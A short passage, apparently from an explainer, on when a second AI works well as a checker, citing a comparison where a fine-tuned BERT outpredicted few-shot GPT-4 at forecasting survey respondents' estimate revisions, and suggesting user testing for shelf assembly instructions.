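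A second AI does better when it has been trained on the behaviour it is supposed to predict. Vafa and colleagues compared how well several models predicted whether a respondent would revise an estimate. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, the small BERT model, trained on more than 18,000 survey answers, scored 0.81, while GPT-4, given ten examples, scored 0.64. A second AI can also be a good checker when it doesn't have to predict whether people will be confused, as with the classifier that caught most of the dangerous commands. It would be better to give the shelf instructions to a few people who have never put up a shelf and see where they stop.
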